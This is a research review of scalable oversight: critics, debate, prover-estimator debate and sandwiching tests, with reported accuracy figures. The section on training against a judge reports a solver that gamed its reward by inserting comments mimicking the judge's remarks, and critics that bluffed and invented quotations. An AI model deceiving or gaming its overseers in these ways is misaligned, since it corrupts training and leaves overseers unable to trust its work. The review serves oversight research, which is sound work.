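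The procedure takes a lot of the experts' time. Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2005), in *Towards Reducing Human Involvement in Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, therefore added a store of old cases with their best-rated solutions, and a software stand-in for each expert. When an expert is absent, the stand-in gives that expert's latest answer to the same case. If the expert never saw the case, the stand-in copies the colleague who most often gave the same answers as the expert. If there is none, it answers "unknown". It produces ratings in the same way.

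The researchers tested this on choosing a wine for dinner, a subject they hoped unpaid experts would enjoy. Three experts worked through 42 dinners in four sessions of 28 dinners each. In each of the last three sessions, one expert had a stand-in but answered as well, for comparison. Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez, in *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, report how often the two matched:

| Session | Expert | Same wine chosen | Same rating given | Overall match |
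|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 14 | 24 of 49 | 43% |
| 3 | 2 | 17 of 28 | 61 of 98 | 62% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 of 28 | 82 of 122 | 60% |

A rating could only be "correct" or "incorrect", so the first stand-in's ratings matched its expert's about as often as coin tosses would. The later figures are better, but they don't show that stand-ins improve with experience, because each session tested a different expert.

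The stand-ins always had an earlier answer by the same expert to draw on, so many of the mismatches arose because the experts had changed their minds. Others came from a faulty rule that made the stand-in rate every wine as incorrect except the one the expert had last chosen for that dinner, although the expert might have accepted several. Knauf and colleagues later removed this rule.

The store of old solutions was more useful. For 24 of the 28 dinners in the last session, it supplied a wine that nobody had proposed that day, and for two of those dinners the expert panel rated that wine best, above the experts' own proposals. But neither the store nor the stand-ins can judge a case that no expert has seen, so they save experts' time but don't extend what experts can check.

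### Splitting up the question

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. One approach is to split a hard question into parts that the judge can check. Christiano and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes their version as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard one.

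*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) mentions a task where this could help. An AI system writes a statement summarizing the opinions of 1,000 people, and a judge has to decide whether it is faithful to them. Few judges could keep 1,000 opinions in mind, but they could compare the statement with the opinions in 50 batches of 20.

The judge sees only one small task at a time, so the tasks together must settle the whole question. For example, a judge who checks that every opinion in the statement is real would not discover that the statement left out a view held by 300 people. Dividing the question well may take expertise.

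The judge must also be very reliable on each part. If the final verdict is right only when all 50 checks are right, a judge with 99 per cent accuracy on each check and independent errors reaches the right verdict about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

### Adding a critic

A judge can also read an answer together with a model's criticism of it. The critic may point to something the judge can confirm without trusting the critic, such as an input that makes a program crash. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022), criticism from a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for computer code.

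The critic has to find faults that the judge would miss, and the judge has to check them. With good criticism, the judge approves fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones. If the critic invents faults, the judge approves fewer of both. The approval rates stay the same when the critic shares the system's mistaken belief.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to criticise. Criticism can therefore keep up with more capable systems only if critics improve at least as fast as answers become harder to criticise.

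### Two models on opposite sides

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each model improves its chance of winning by exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on the premise that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

Debate can greatly reduce what the judge has to check. Suppose an argument has ten parts, each part rests on ten smaller claims, and so on for four levels, which makes 10,000 basic claims. If the argument is wrong, the opponent points to the faulty part at each level, so after four choices the judge has to check only one claim.

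Irving and colleagues showed that, if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time to solve. The result depends on an opponent who can always find the faulty part of an argument.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater's opponent is sure an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Suppose a debater argues that a dam is safe on the basis of 100 engineering estimates, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows that dams of this design have failed and is sure the conclusion is false, but can't tell which estimate is to blame. An opponent who picks one at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error. The judge can't accept "there must be a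 mistake somewhere" as a refutation, because a dishonest opponent could make the same objection to a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a revised form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits the main claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

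In the dam example, the estimator could give each of the 100 estimates a 99 per cent chance of being right, which fits a case where one is wrong and nobody knows which. A prover who doesn't know which estimate is wrong can't reliably pick a probability that is too low or too high, so hiding the error brings no advantage.

The method requires stability, which means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly change the probability of the main claim. Suppose the dam is safe only if all of the 100 independent estimates are right. If each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the dam has a 37 per cent chance of being safe. At 99.9 per cent each, the chance is 90 per cent. Few estimators could reliably tell 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent. An argument is more stable if its conclusion would still hold when several estimates are wrong.

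According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, when stability fails, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a true one. In that case the judge loses the help but is not misled. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) equates stability with fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in complexity theory that roughly measures how many separate groups of subclaims could each overturn the conclusion.

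These guarantees assume that both models play almost as well as possible. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play this well. They used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator, on questions about long passages. Larger models checked the final subclaims. The two copies learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges. In a few debates between untrained copies, the estimator appeared to have a perfect score because it had failed to state a valid probability.

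Guan and Hou argue that model size doesn't fully explain the failure, and that training may not lead to the strategies the theory favours. But a model this small may be unable to split up a long argument or estimate probabilities well, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models would do.

### Testing the help on known answers

To learn whether help works, an evaluator needs questions that the judge can't answer reliably but someone else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed such tests in 2021, and people often call them sandwiching, because the system's ability lies between the non-expert judges' and the experts'. The judges work with and without help, and the evaluator scores both sets of verdicts against the experts' answers, or without experts if the correct answers are already known.

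In an early test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable language model while answering general-knowledge questions and questions about passages they had little time to read. They did better than either the model alone or people without it.

A gain like this doesn't necessarily mean people caught the model's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple form of help. They concluded that people had probably given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model.

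If a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model gets 70 per cent right both among those 40 and among the other 60, the person can answer the 40 and accept the model's answers to the rest, of which 42 are right. Together they get 82 right, more than either would alone. Later, a better model gets all 40 of the person's questions right and 54 of the other 60. The same strategy now scores 94, the same as the model alone, because the person can't catch any of the model's six errors.

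Most early debate experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations from it. In the first of these tests, short debates did not help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, then reported that people judging debates between people were 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

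Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it. For weaker model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. The main result was that judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilful, but Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, noted that they had tested this only on QuALITY.

These results may show that debate is good at bringing out hidden evidence, which is easier than helping someone follow reasoning that is too hard for them. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat letting the weaker model answer alone.

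Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak comparison. In many of the experiments, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50 per cent. If the adviser chose its own answers and was right 90 per cent of the time, the same judge would score 90 per cent.

### People and models as judges of the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden text on 507 people and several language models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. About half the people started with a false belief about the general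 topic.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. A separate group of people who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

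People's final accuracy was still low. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9 per cent of the time. Some of the gain may have come from people who guessed badly at first and guessed again. Debate probably corrected some false beliefs, but a single person's verdict was still unreliable afterwards.

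Combining verdicts helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups went from 45.8 per cent correct before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Confidence was also informative. Of the people who were at least 85 per cent confident after reading a debate, 75 per cent were right, but this group made up little more than a quarter of the judges.

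Larger panels of model judges did not do significantly better than smaller ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority with the right answer abandoned it in 16.5 per cent of cases, while a judge in the minority with a wrong answer switched to the right one in only 8.6 per cent. In panels of different models, the rates were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent respectively. This is another reason to avoid panels whose members share the same errors.

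### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program could check.

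The table gives the share of problems each model could solve alone. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
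| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points |

In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the first criticism.

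Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the table shows that help can work even when the gap in ability is large. The judge with the largest gap could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained 14 points. A critic can point out that a proposed rule fails on one of the puzzle's example grids, and the judge can confirm this without knowing the solution. The benefit seems to depend on whether the judge can check the particular fault that the critic identifies.

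Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared it with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this procedure, but two groups of stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to follow, but it gets no warning when both models make the same mistake.

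### What happens when a model trains against its judge

The tests so far used models that had not been trained to persuade the judge that graded them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using rewards from a smaller judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems on its own. The researchers had the answers but used them only to measure the results.

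When the judge saw only the solution, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy first rose and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own remarks. Almost every solution contained such comments by 60 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic, and didn't collapse afterwards. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and so couldn't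 stop training then.

The benefit depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), solvers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

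The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Critics then bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a single criticism.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved slowly, although a similar critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. A critic that can identify a wrong solution may therefore still fail to convince a weak judge.

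### Does help stop working as the gap grows?

Help from a single adviser seems to get worse as the adviser gets stronger. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate, because the advisers argued for wrong answers half the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, Julian Michael said the model judge had believed its adviser about 90 per cent of the time. He and his colleagues then trained a better-calibrated judge. Debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

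*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of gaps in ability between overseer and system. They measured how models of different ability performed in four oversight games, including debate and finding deliberate flaws in code. They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger, an advantage that earns a chess player about 91 per cent of the points. The estimated success rate was about 52 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for the other games, and these rates fell further against stronger systems.

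The Elo figures describe general ability, whereas Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the ability to check particular faults matters more. The two findings are compatible. As a system improves, more of its errors will probably be ones the judge can't confirm even after a critic points them out. Where every error has a simple counterexample, as in many programming problems, help could keep working even when the system is much stronger than the judge.

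### From known answers to unknown ones

Every accuracy figure above comes from questions with known answers. To apply such a figure to questions without known answers, an evaluator must assume that the judge's error rates stay about the same and must know how often the system is right.

Suppose a judge with help approves 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones on questions with known answers, and the system is right 80 per cent of the time. About 97 per cent of the approved answers are then right. On harder questions, the system may be right only 40 per cent of the time. If the judge's error rates don't change, 86 per cent of the approved answers are right. If the judge still approves 90 per cent of right answers but now approves 40 per cent of wrong ones, because their errors are harder to spot, the figure drops to 60 per cent.

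The inference is stronger if the evaluator has tested the help at several gaps in ability between judge and system and found that it works nearly as well when the gap is larger. The system should also have been trained against the same judge with the same form of help, because the Gemini solver's tricks appeared only during training. If later events or formal proofs answer some of the open questions, the evaluator can check the judge's earlier verdicts against those answers.

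Evaluators can also plant errors. They take a correct answer, have a strong model write the most convincing wrong version it can, and mix that version with answers whose correctness nobody knows. If the judge, with help, catches all 100 of 100 planted errors, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the judge, with the same help, misses fewer than about 3 per cent of errors of that kind. The system must not be able to tell which questions are tests.

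Kenton and colleagues give two other reasons for caution. Their judge and solver had similar designs and training, while people and a far more capable system might misunderstand each other in different ways. They also expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in subjects with no clear right answer. Michael and colleagues warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge, which would leave the debate in a stalemate.

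Practical experience can't yet fill these gaps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Planted errors are also limited as a test, because an evaluator can plant only mistakes that somebody already recognizes. A judge could catch every planted error and still approve an answer that rests on a false belief shared by the system, its critic and the experts who designed the test.
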